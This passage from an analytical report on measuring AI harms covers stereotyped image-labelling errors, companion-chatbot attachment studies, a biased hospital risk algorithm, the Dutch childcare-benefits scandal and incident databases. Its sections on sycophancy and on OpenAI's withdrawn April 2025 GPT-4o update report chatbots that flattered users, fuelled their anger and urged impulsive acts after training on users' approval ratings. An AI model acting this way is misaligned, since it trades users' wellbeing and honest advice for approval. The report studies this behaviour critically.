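The participants then estimated whether men or women use the objects more and who tends to be the homemaker. They rated women's warmth and competence, and answered questions about their feelings towards women and about sexist attitudes. They also tagged and captioned pictures, a task the researchers chose because online workers often label the images that developers use to train models, so a change in how viewers label images could introduce a stereotype into the next system.

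After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no significant differences in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. With 200 people in each condition, the study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations on a single measure, and a lower chance after the correction. The result is good evidence against a large immediate change in people's minds, but the study could easily have missed a smaller one. Earlier research suggests that any effect would be small. In one experiment with image search, biased results accounted for about 7% of a person's opinion on how many women work in an occupation.

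The researchers tested for experiential harm in two further experiments, in which every participant rated all three kinds of error from 0 to 9. In one, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each error. In the other, 300 people considered errors involving 60 objects and reported harm such as feeling upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The table gives the differences in points.

| Comparison | Participants | All | Women | Men |
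|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing minus neutral | 100 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.18* |
| Reinforcing minus violating | 100 | 0.28* | 0.73 | −0.16* |
| Reinforcing minus neutral | 300 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reinforcing minus violating | 300 | About 0* | 0.25 | −0.34 |

An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant. In both experiments, women found stereotype-reinforcing errors more harmful than neutral ones, by about one point in the first and two-thirds of a point in the second.

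To explain why an error would hurt people without changing what they believe, Wang and colleagues suggest that changes in belief are too diffuse and slow for a short experiment to detect. People learn stereotypes from every part of society, so three more pictures add little to a lifetime of exposure. But a person can feel demeaned by a stereotype the moment she sees it, much as a familiar insult can hurt without changing anyone's opinion.

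The experiments also differed in method, which may account for part of the gap. Participants in the belief study each saw one version of the page and answered mostly indirect questions. Those in the rating experiments could compare the kinds of error and were asked openly about harm. Having each person rate several kinds of error can detect smaller differences, but it also makes it easier for participants to guess what the researchers expect. Rating an error in a survey is also milder than finding it in one's own photo album, so the scores are closer to judgements about harm than to a record of harm people experienced.

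### Why some errors troubled men more

In the experiment with 300 people, men rated stereotype-violating errors 0.34 points worse than stereotype-reinforcing ones. To understand why, Wang and colleagues separated the 13 stereotypical objects that people can wear, such as lipstick, necklaces and ties, from the other 27.

For objects that people do not wear, men rated the two kinds of error nearly the same, while women rated the reinforcing errors 0.49 points worse. For wearable objects, the published coefficients imply that both men and women rated the violating errors, such as lipstick on a man, worse than the reinforcing ones, men by about 0.97 points and women by about 0.20.

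The researchers offer several explanations. One is *precarious manhood*, the idea that men have to keep proving their masculinity and feel anxious when something threatens it. Another is transphobia, here a negative reaction to a mismatch between a person's perceived gender and what they wear. A third is a more general backlash against people who break gender norms. The ratings fit all three, and the analysis was exploratory, so another study would have to measure these attitudes and test whether they predict the ratings.

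### Whether reported harm should decide what to fix

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors*, an earlier version of the work, that the presence of harm "cannot be the sole guide" to which errors developers should fix first. They think developers should give less weight to men's reported discomfort about lipstick if it expresses transphobia or a fragile sense of masculinity. They draw on philosophical work about whose testimony people tend to disbelieve and about what members of an oppressed group are well placed to know.

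Following the ratings would harm other people, which supports their argument. The easiest way to stop the software from labeling men as wearing lipstick is to require stronger evidence before it applies that label to a man's picture. The software would then miss more men who really are wearing lipstick, and searches of their own albums would miss those pictures. The same would happen to trans women whom the software classifies as men. These people are few, so their ratings would hardly affect an average, and following the ranking would shift harm from a large group to a small one.

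A simple alternative is to count only the ratings of the group shown in the error. This gives full weight to women's objections to the oven, but also to men's objections to the lipstick, because the lipstick pictures show men. To treat these objections differently, Wang and colleagues need a further judgement about which group is oppressed or which motives deserve respect.

That judgement is risky, because a company could use the same reasoning to dismiss any complaint it finds inconvenient. A rating also does not show why someone gave it. One man may give an error 7 out of 9 because he dislikes trans people, and another because classmates bullied him for looking feminine. The second study suggests asking people for their reasons. A developer could then discount a particular reason no matter who gives it, but would have to apply the same standard to the women who objected to lipstick on men.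 The researchers are right that a harm score is not enough to set priorities, but their argument does not provide a rule for setting them.

### Chatbots, loneliness and attachment

Experiments on chatbots can last longer, because participants can talk to one every day. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to an emotionally engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or anything they liked).

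The differences between conditions were small. At the end, the model coefficients for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging voice, compared with text. For emotional dependence on the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5, they were −0.07 and −0.11. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06).

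These comparisons hold daily use constant, but people with the engaging voice chose to talk for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 minutes for text. If longer use makes people more dependent, holding use constant removes the part of the voice's effect that comes from longer use. The advantage of voice could then be smaller than the coefficients suggest.

The study is best known for a different result, that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. The researchers did not randomise how long people talked, so heavy and light users may have differed from the start. On average, participants became less lonely and socialised less over the month. Fang and colleagues could not attribute either change to the chatbot, because everyone in the study used one and the holidays or the season might have caused the changes.

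*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) provides the missing comparison, between participants who chatted with the companion app Replika every day for 21 days and participants who played word games instead. This design can separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the time of year, but not from every difference between a conversation and a word game.

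Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the attribute more precisely. They varied how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user, for instance by claiming experiences of its own or showing personal interest. They found a direction in the internal numbers of Meta's Llama 3.1 that corresponds to this behaviour, and added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that the behaviour increased steadily with the amount added and that the text stayed coherent.

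In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom had a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. The engagement advantage fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. But sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, was 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose over the month. Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate warmth.

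The sadness does not necessarily indicate harm, since people are also sad when a good holiday ends. It rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, so it may partly be a reaction to the end of the study. However, Kirk and colleagues argue that a healthy relationship becomes more rewarding as attachment grows, and their participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. Four weeks of use also brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. That is not itself a harm, but it matters if people give up time with friends for the conversations.

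The fading appeal also matters for how developers test chatbots, because they often train models on the preferences people express after brief conversations. In this trial, people enjoyed a warm chatbot less a month later than in their first conversation.

### Flattering answers

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments, with 804 and 800 participants, in which researchers varied whether the answers were sycophantic. In the live version, participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict with another person. Those who received sycophantic answers rated themselves 1.06 points more in the right than those who received non-sycophantic answers, and 0.51 points less likely to repair the relationship (95% confidence interval about 0.25 to 0.78).

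The same people rated the sycophantic answers 0.38 points higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 0.51 points higher. A company that tracked only satisfaction would conclude that the sycophantic version was better. Any harm from the unrepaired quarrel would fall partly on a friend or partner who never used the chatbot and was not surveyed. The experiment measured intentions, though, and some people who say they will not apologise change their minds, while others may be right not to apologise.

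*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined choices that people were already leaning towards. Compared with a control group, a baseline chatbot moved people slightly away from their initial leaning, while a more sycophantic version had no clear effect in either direction. This suggests that flattery does not always entrench people's views. The sycophantic version looks harmless next to the control group, but it left people with slightly less doubt than the baseline chatbot did, which is a disadvantage if their first leaning was wrong. Because the result depends on the comparison, evaluators have to state what a flattering chatbot would replace.

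### What self-reports can reveal

Nearly all the outcomes in these experiments are self-reported. In their review of 791 published measures, Rismani and colleagues found that about 137 (17.3%) rely on self-reports. Roughly 89 of these concern interpersonal harm, and fewer than 50 concern the other four types of harm combined.

Self-reports can reveal differences between cases that look identical in the system's records. If a system wrongly reports an oven or a bowl in a picture of a woman, an accuracy test counts either mistake as one error. But women in the first rating experiment found stereotype-reinforcing errors about a point more harmful than neutral ones.

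Self-reports can also show that an attribute has several parts. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots that researchers had made more or less sycophantic. Their ratings of the two kinds differed by 2.32 standard deviations, so they could easily tell them apart. People who found a chatbot obsequious tended to have less favourable attitudes (correlations from −0.19 to −0.32), while those who found it excited tended to have more favourable ones (0.25 to 0.33). The overall sycophancy score had almost no correlation with attitudes because its parts correlated with them in opposite directions. A developer who used only the overall score might conclude that users do not care about sycophancy.

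People cannot report harm they have not noticed, and those who valued the sycophantic answers may have been worse off for them. Others report distress even though the system has treated nobody badly, or for reasons an evaluator would not want to act on. People also disagree about the same behaviour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in 9.46% of the user discussions it analysed and positive feelings in 9.96%. Some users described constant validation as therapeutic, while others thought it encouraged bad decisions. People who post in a forum are not a random sample, so these figures do not show how common either view is among users.

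Researchers can check perception with a task that has a right answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 participants tried to discover a rule using feedback that tended either to confirm or to disconfirm their guess. They then rated their confidence, which the researchers could compare with whether they had found the rule. Most decisions that people discuss with chatbots have no right answer to check against. For a quarrel, a researcher could ask the other person involved, or contact both people some months later.

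The wording of a question can also affect the answers. The smaller rating experiment on stereotypes asked about personal harm and found no significant difference between reinforcing and neutral errors among men, while the larger one asked about particular feelings and found a small difference. The experiments also differed in the number of people and the choice of objects, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered. Fang and colleagues note that any self-report depends on people answering accurately and truthfully, which may be hardest for questions about dependence.

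### Slow, rare and indirect harm

Suppose one page of stereotyped search results changes a viewer's beliefs by 0.01 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group. Seeing 100 such pages would shift the viewer's beliefs by one standard deviation if the changes last and add up, but would have almost no lasting effect if each change fades within an hour. A short experiment that finds no effect is compatible with both possibilities. Guessing which is right is risky, since Kirk and colleagues found that appeal and attachment moved in opposite directions over the weeks.

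Longer studies are usually not randomised. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But someone who has lost friends may turn to a chatbot, so the loss could explain both the use and the unhappiness. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for the people who dropped out, but the correction depends on assumptions about how they differ from those who stayed.

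Trials can also miss rare harms. If a trial with 981 participants found no case of a severe crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would be 300,000 people for a product with 100 million users. A responsible trial also makes such harm less likely than it is in ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, monitored their participants continuously, while a teenager who talks to a companion app at night has no such monitoring.

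Individual randomisation also misses harms that spread from one person to another. If chatbots make users less willing to apologise, those users' friends in the control group are affected too, and the difference between the groups will understate the harm. Researchers could detect these harms by randomising whole schools or towns and surveying both users and non-users. A company could make a similar comparison at a larger scale by introducing a change in some regions months before others, provided it recorded outcomes other than how often people came back.

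## Tracing harms from systems in use

Case investigators start with people a system has already affected and work back to the hazard, whereas experimenters create a hazard and then look for harm. In three well-documented cases, the investigators had inside access to the system: researchers had a hospital's records, a regulator could demand documents, and a company was examining its own product.

### Patients who missed extra care

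Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year in the United States. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

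The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

Black patients missed help that went to healthier white patients, a lost opportunity that is an allocative harm. To estimate its size, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers did not follow the patients who missed out to see how much their health suffered.

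The hazardous state, one step back from the harm, was that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe.

The attribute behind this was the model's *label*, the outcome developers train a model to predict. The hospital wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted the cost of their care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average. All the patients had insurance, but insurance does not provide transport, time off work or a doctor the patient trusts. Obermeyer and colleagues point to such barriers, and to discrimination by doctors, as likely reasons for the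 difference.

Before this study, evaluators had mostly measured how accurately such software predicted costs. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading products this way, including this one. By that standard, the software treated Black and white patients almost equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

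An invented example shows why accuracy concealed the hazard. Two patients each have four chronic conditions. One receives all the care she needs, which costs $10,000. The other cannot get time off work for appointments, so her care costs $8,000. A perfect predictor of cost gives them scores of 10,000 and 8,000, and a hospital with a threshold of 9,000 helps only the first patient. A less accurate model that predicted similar costs for both would have treated them more equally, so making the software better at predicting cost could have made the hazard worse.

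Comparing selection rates would not have helped either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify. An evaluator who applied the 80% rule would have found no disadvantage for Black patients, because the rule does not account for how ill people are. The software also learned the racial difference in spending even though its inputs excluded race.

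Obermeyer and colleagues found the hazard by comparing illness between groups at the same score, using diagnoses and laboratory results the hospital already held. They then trained three models on the same data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
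|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found patients who were ill and expensive to treat, so a developer could have defended using any of them. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

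The hospital's doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. A hospital that relied on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes could have used this comparison to check whether they did.

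The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the label with a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Because this test used existing records, it demonstrates a smaller hazard but does not measure how many more patients later received care.

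### Dutch parents accused of fraud

In the Netherlands, about 583,000 households receive a state childcare allowance. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded money back, sometimes thousands of euros. A parent's debt depended on the law, officials' decisions and whether an appeal could succeed, as well as on the office's risk model, though people often attribute the scandal to an algorithm.

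The law made large debts possible. Toeslagen paid the allowance in advance, usually before checking the application, and reclaimed any overpayment much later. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld an interpretation under which a parent who could not account for part of the costs could lose the whole year's allowance. A parent who received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own contribution might owe the full €10,000. While the court accepted that interpretation, an appeal gave her little protection, even if everyone agreed that the missing amount was €500.

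Officials at Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits office, decided whom to pursue, and *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), examines how they used applicants' nationality. From 2011, Toeslagen focused increasingly on fraud, partly because of political choices. A criminal group strengthened this focus by bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses and claiming benefits in their names. Officials later searched for unusual numbers of applications by nationality. In two investigations, a suspicion of fraud led them to request data on every applicant with a particular nationality.

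The National Ombudsman had already concluded in 2017 that the office's approach was disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee had later found that the office deliberately crossed the limits of enforcement.

The risk model had the narrower role of selecting applications for staff to check. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and combined a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, into a score from 0 to 1. Each month, staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The director of Toeslagen told the investigators that lacking Dutch nationality raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own.

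The hazardous state was therefore that applicants without Dutch nationality were more likely to be checked because of their nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this discriminatory and unnecessary. A foreign parent's right to the allowance depends partly on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for it. Like the hospital software, the model used an available variable, nationality, that did not match what the office needed to know.

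A high score could delay the payment and lead to a request for documents. If staff approved the application, the parent received the money, including arrears. The delay could be serious for a family that needed the money that month, but it is different from an accusation of fraud or a demand to repay a year's allowance. In a letter to parliament published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government corrected an earlier statement that the model indicated likely fraud, explaining that it indicated applications likely to be incorrect.

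Press coverage was also unclear about which data the model used. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the system still recorded the dual nationality of 1.4 million people in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of an allowance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that keeping these records was unlawful, but that the risk model never used a second nationality and treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. Officials investigating organised fraud looked up second nationalities in some cases, so the hazard for dual nationals came from how officials used the records.

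Toeslagen had repeatedly tested whether its indicators helped to predict incorrect applications. It removed the nationality indicator in October 2018 because that indicator no longer helped. The test measured how useful the model was to the office, so a discriminatory indicator could have passed it.

Predictive value can also be misleading if the training examples come from unequal checks. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 10% of each group's applications are wrong. Staff check 500 applications from the first group and 100 from the second, and find 50 and 10 errors. If developers record every unchecked application as correct, the error rates appear to be 5% and 1%. A model trained on these records would direct even more checks to the first group. Whether this happened at Toeslagen depends on how it chose its training examples.

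Each part of the system needed its own measurement:

| Part of the system | What it contributed | What could have revealed the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Law and its interpretation | Turned small errors into large debts | The amount reclaimed divided by the amount paid in error |
| Officials | Treated parents as suspects and searched by nationality | The share of suspicions that proved correct, by nationality |
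| Risk model | Raised the scores of applicants without Dutch nationality | The share of correct applications sent for checking, by nationality |
| Appeals | Left unjust decisions in place | The share of unjust demands reversed, and the time this took |

The parent with the missing €500 owed €10,000, which is 20 times the amount in dispute. She would have owed the same even if a developer had removed nationality from the model and made its errors equal across groups. The share of demands reversed on appeal would need a careful definition, because a court that applies a harsh rule correctly will reverse very few decisions.

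Poor records made the harm harder to trace. Staff who checked an application could not see which indicators had raised its score, so they could not have explained the selection to a parent. An employee had deleted the nationality searches and their results, and nobody could later establish how often officials had run them. The tax authority told the regulator in July 2017 that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. It did not correct this until April 2019.

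Toeslagen stopped using the model in July 2020, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later announced fines of €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), partly because the office had kept second nationalities without a legal basis until June 2020. The government wrote in its response, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, that the office no longer processed second nationalities at all.

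### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

This describes a hazardous state, but the company wrote much less about harm. It mentioned risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but did not identify anyone who was injured or estimate how many people followed bad advice. The randomised experiments on flattering chatbots make some harm plausible, but they cannot show what happened to ChatGPT's users that weekend.

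The model's readiness to agree with and encourage its users was the attribute out of bounds. OpenAI links the change to the *reward signals* used in training. These signals rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

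The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they may have made the model too agreeable. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the contribution of each change is uncertain.

OpenAI's tests before the release were extensive:

- Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good.
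- Safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health.
- A small share of users tried the new version in a comparison with the old one, and the results suggested that they liked it.
- Expert testers talked to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, including emotional reliance, but their results did not yet affect release decisions. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. In hazard analysis terms, the feedback reached the people in control, but they gave more weight to a measure that sycophancy itself could improve, since users who enjoy being told they are right will give the answer a thumbs-up.

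A direct test would have been possible. An evaluator could write up 100 quarrels, tell each one once from each person's side, and ask the chatbot who is right. If the old version tells both people they are right in 10 quarrels and the new version does so in 35, the new version more often adapts its judgement to whoever is asking. Human reviewers could then check whether the answers also encourage people to act rashly, since agreeing about a quarrel is less dangerous than agreeing that someone should stop taking medication.

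The evaluator would have to test the combined update as well as its parts. Suppose the company rejects any change that adds more than 10 to the number of quarrels in which the system tells both sides they are right. Three changes that add 8 each would pass separately, but if their effects add up, the combined update would add 24.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative and user comparisons look good. It also planned an early testing phase that users could opt into. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change its training methods to steer the model away from flattery. These are commitments to measure and control the hazard. Their effect depends on what the new tests contain and what result would stop a release.

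### Later claims about long conversations

Claims about people who became delusional or suicidal after long conversations with ChatGPT should be treated separately from the April update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy and OpenAI's response starts from a press article by Kashmir Hill about users whose conversations had sent them "spiraling". Such accounts can describe a person's experience in detail, including changes that relatives noticed over weeks.

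But the April version was available for only a few days, and journalists have described similar cases from before its release. A person who became unwell over several months would have used more than one version of the model. Withdrawing the update could therefore have removed one source of the hazard but left others.

Families have also sued OpenAI, alleging that long conversations with ChatGPT contributed to relatives' suicides. A complaint gives one side's account and quotes the messages that side selected. To judge the chatbot's contribution, an investigator would need the full conversations, their dates and model versions, and evidence about the person's health before and during them. The investigator would also have to consider what would probably have happened without the chatbot. A person may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and the chatbot may then make the crisis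 worse, so evidence that the crisis came first would not rule out harm from the chatbot.

The measurements would also differ from those for the April update. A test with single questions can miss a chatbot that answers sensibly at first but gives in to the user after 50 messages. An evaluator would have to hold one long conversation and record when the answers changed. For example, a chatbot might challenge a false belief in 95 of 100 conversations at the first message but in only 60 at the hundredth.

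### What incident reports can establish

Incident databases collect cases like these. The public AI Incident Database groups reports about the same event, many of them from the press, and records details such as the date, the alleged developer and the people harmed or nearly harmed. The OECD runs a monitor based on news articles, and its definitions distinguish incidents from hazards that could plausibly lead to them. An evaluator can search such collections for kinds of harm that existing tests do not cover, and use the reports to write new tests.

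The number of reports does not give the rate of harm, because the rate also depends on how much a system is used. Suppose a database contains 50 reports about a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, roughly the number OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in April 2025, and 5 reports about one with a million weekly users. The larger chatbot has ten times as many reports, but the smaller one has 50 times as many per million users (5 compared with 0.1).

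Even this comparison assumes that journalists and users report the same share of harm for both products. If harm from a famous chatbot is more likely to make the news, reports will overstate its relative danger. People may also spend an hour a day with one chatbot and a minute with the other, in which case reports per hour of use would be a fairer comparison. A rise in reports over time could likewise mean more harm, more users or more press interest.

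A count also depends on what a database treats as one incident. The Dutch scandal could be recorded as one incident although it involved thousands of demands for money, and one offensive chatbot answer would also be recorded as one. The total of two doesn't measure how many people were affected or how badly.

Some harms produce no reports. A patient left out of the hospital programme could not know that a healthier person had qualified with a higher score, and might never have heard of the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues found the pattern only by comparing thousands of records, so it would not have appeared in a database that relied on complaints. By contrast, users of an obviously flattering chatbot can share examples within minutes.

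Reports rarely establish causes either, because they seldom contain measurements of the system. A report may name a chatbot but omit its version, its settings or the instructions the company added. If OpenAI had linked dated complaints to the version each person was using, it could have compared complaints per million conversations before, during and after the April update. A rate that rose with the update and fell after its withdrawal would be evidence that the update caused the complaints. Publicity could produce a similar pattern, so investigators would also want to rate a random sample of all conversations from each period.

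Researchers who analyse incident collections face these limits too. They can reliably describe what the reports contain, such as which kinds of harm journalists cover. To determine which kinds of system are most dangerous, they need usage totals and measurements that usually only the companies have.

### Measuring again after release

Companies could fill part of this gap by continuing to measure their systems after release, but the research literature offers little guidance on how to do so. Rismani and colleagues report that only a few of the papers they reviewed, all on energy use and carbon emissions, discussed how their proposed measures could support long-term monitoring. Most measures describe a single moment, although many harms develop gradually.

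Monitoring can find problems that tests before launch miss, as it did with the recent ChatGPT update. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days after the full release, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

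This hazard was unusually easy to notice because many people saw the change at once and could compare the new answers with the old. A slow increase in emotional dependence would produce no sudden wave of complaints. To detect it, a company could survey the same random sample of users every few months. It would also have to keep surveying people who stopped using the product, because the people harmed most might be among them.

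Repeated measurement can reveal a trend that a single result cannot show. Suppose a hospital decides that two groups of patients with the same risk score should differ by no more than 0.5 chronic conditions on average. The difference is 0.2 before launch, 0.35 after one year and 0.5 after two. Every result meets the criterion, but the next one will not if the trend continues. Seeing this, the hospital could look for the cause before more patients missed the programme.

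The comparison works only if the hospital keeps the measure the same. If doctors begin to record mild conditions more carefully in one group, the difference between the groups will change even if patients' health does not. Laboratory results could serve as a check, as they did in the original study.

Harm can also accumulate while the system stays the same. Toeslagen paid parents in advance and often reclaimed the money long afterwards. A parent who wrongly receives €600 a month owes €600 after one month and €14,400 after two years. The second sum may ruin a family that could have repaid the first. An official who measured only the monthly error rate would not see the harm growing. The average time between an error and its discovery would be a better warning, and shortening it would limit the harm even if the number of errors did not fall.

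What an organisation monitors matters as much as how often it monitors. Toeslagen updated its model regularly, and the regulator obtained eight versions of its scoring table dated between March 2016 and April 2019. The office could follow the nationality indicator over several years, but it was tracking the indicator's predictive value. It could have compared how often correct applications from Dutch and non-Dutch parents went to staff for checking.

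That comparison requires data on nationality, which the office should not have used in the model. Removing the data from every record would have prevented one kind of discrimination but made others harder to detect. In the hospital study, the software did not use race, but the researchers could match its scores with the race that patients had reported to the hospital. An independent auditor could do the same with nationality, without giving the data to the staff who decide on benefits. Monitoring chatbots also intrudes on privacy, because the conversations most relevant to harm are often the most personal.

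### Strengths and weaknesses of case evidence

Case evidence concerns people who had something at stake, such as hospital patients who were ill and Dutch parents who were charged with debts. A case also includes parts of the system that a laboratory test leaves out, such as a doctor who follows the software's ranking or a court that upholds a harsh rule. The Dutch case is the clearest example, since an audit of the model would have missed most of what turned a mistaken form into a large debt.

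The three cases support different links between a measurement and a harm. Obermeyer and colleagues connected a model's scores to patients' illnesses and to places in a programme, but did not measure the effect on their health. The Dutch records document demands for money and a discriminatory indicator, but do not show how much of the total harm came from the model. OpenAI documented how training and testing produced a hazardous chatbot, but did not establish what harm it caused.

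Hindsight makes each hazard look easier to find than it was. After the April update, the testers' remark that the model felt slightly off reads as a clear warning. Suppose testers had expressed similar doubts about 20 earlier updates, and 19 had caused no trouble. Stopping a release over any such doubt would have delayed 19 harmless updates to prevent one bad one. That might be worthwhile, but to judge, an evaluator would need the testers' comments on successful launches as well as the failed one.

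The same caution applies to the measurements proposed here. The right comparison is easy to name once we know that spending misrepresented illness, but a developer choosing in advance would have had dozens of possible comparisons and limited time. Checking the label was easier to justify than most of them, because developers knew that they were using cost to represent need, and researchers had known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs.

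Selection bias is harder to correct. People investigate a system because something has gone wrong, so these cases cannot show how often a measure gives a proper warning or how often a hazard causes no harm. The best-documented cases also depend on unusual access. Most researchers cannot obtain both a commercial product's scores and the patients' records, and most companies do not publish an account of a failed launch. Investigators need the underlying records even when a company does publish one, because organizations can misreport events, as the tax authority did in its false statement to its regulator.

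Investigators could reduce this bias by randomly selecting systems in use, including ones that have attracted no complaints, and examining each in the same way. Suppose they examined 50 hospital programmes and found that 10 selected patients by predicted cost. They could compare how ill patients with the same score were in those 10 programmes and in the other 40. This would show how common the hazard was and how often the choice of label correctly predicted harm, which investigators could not learn from a single hospital.

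## What developers evaluate and report

Most people who want to know how an AI system affects its users depend on what its developer publishes, because they cannot search a hospital's records or demand documents as the investigators in those cases could. This is usually a *system card* or *model card*, a document that accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it. Many buyers and policymakers use these results instead of running their own tests.

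### How much developers publish

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined public reporting on seven social impacts of *foundation models*, the general-purpose models that companies build into products. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources such as papers and leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outside evaluators.

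Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on each impact. They gave a 0 for no reported evaluation, 1 for a vague remark that the developer checks for a problem, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail about the method to understand the result. For environmental and financial costs, technical details such as the type of hardware could also earn a 1. Two annotators independently scored each of 390 items and gave the same score 85.4% of the time.

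The scores measure how fully developers described their tests, so a company could get a 3 for thoroughly describing a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. The researchers also left out effects that depend on how a product uses the model, such as lost trust or greater inequality. A developer with full marks would therefore have documented attributes and hazards, but no harms apart from those related to the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators.

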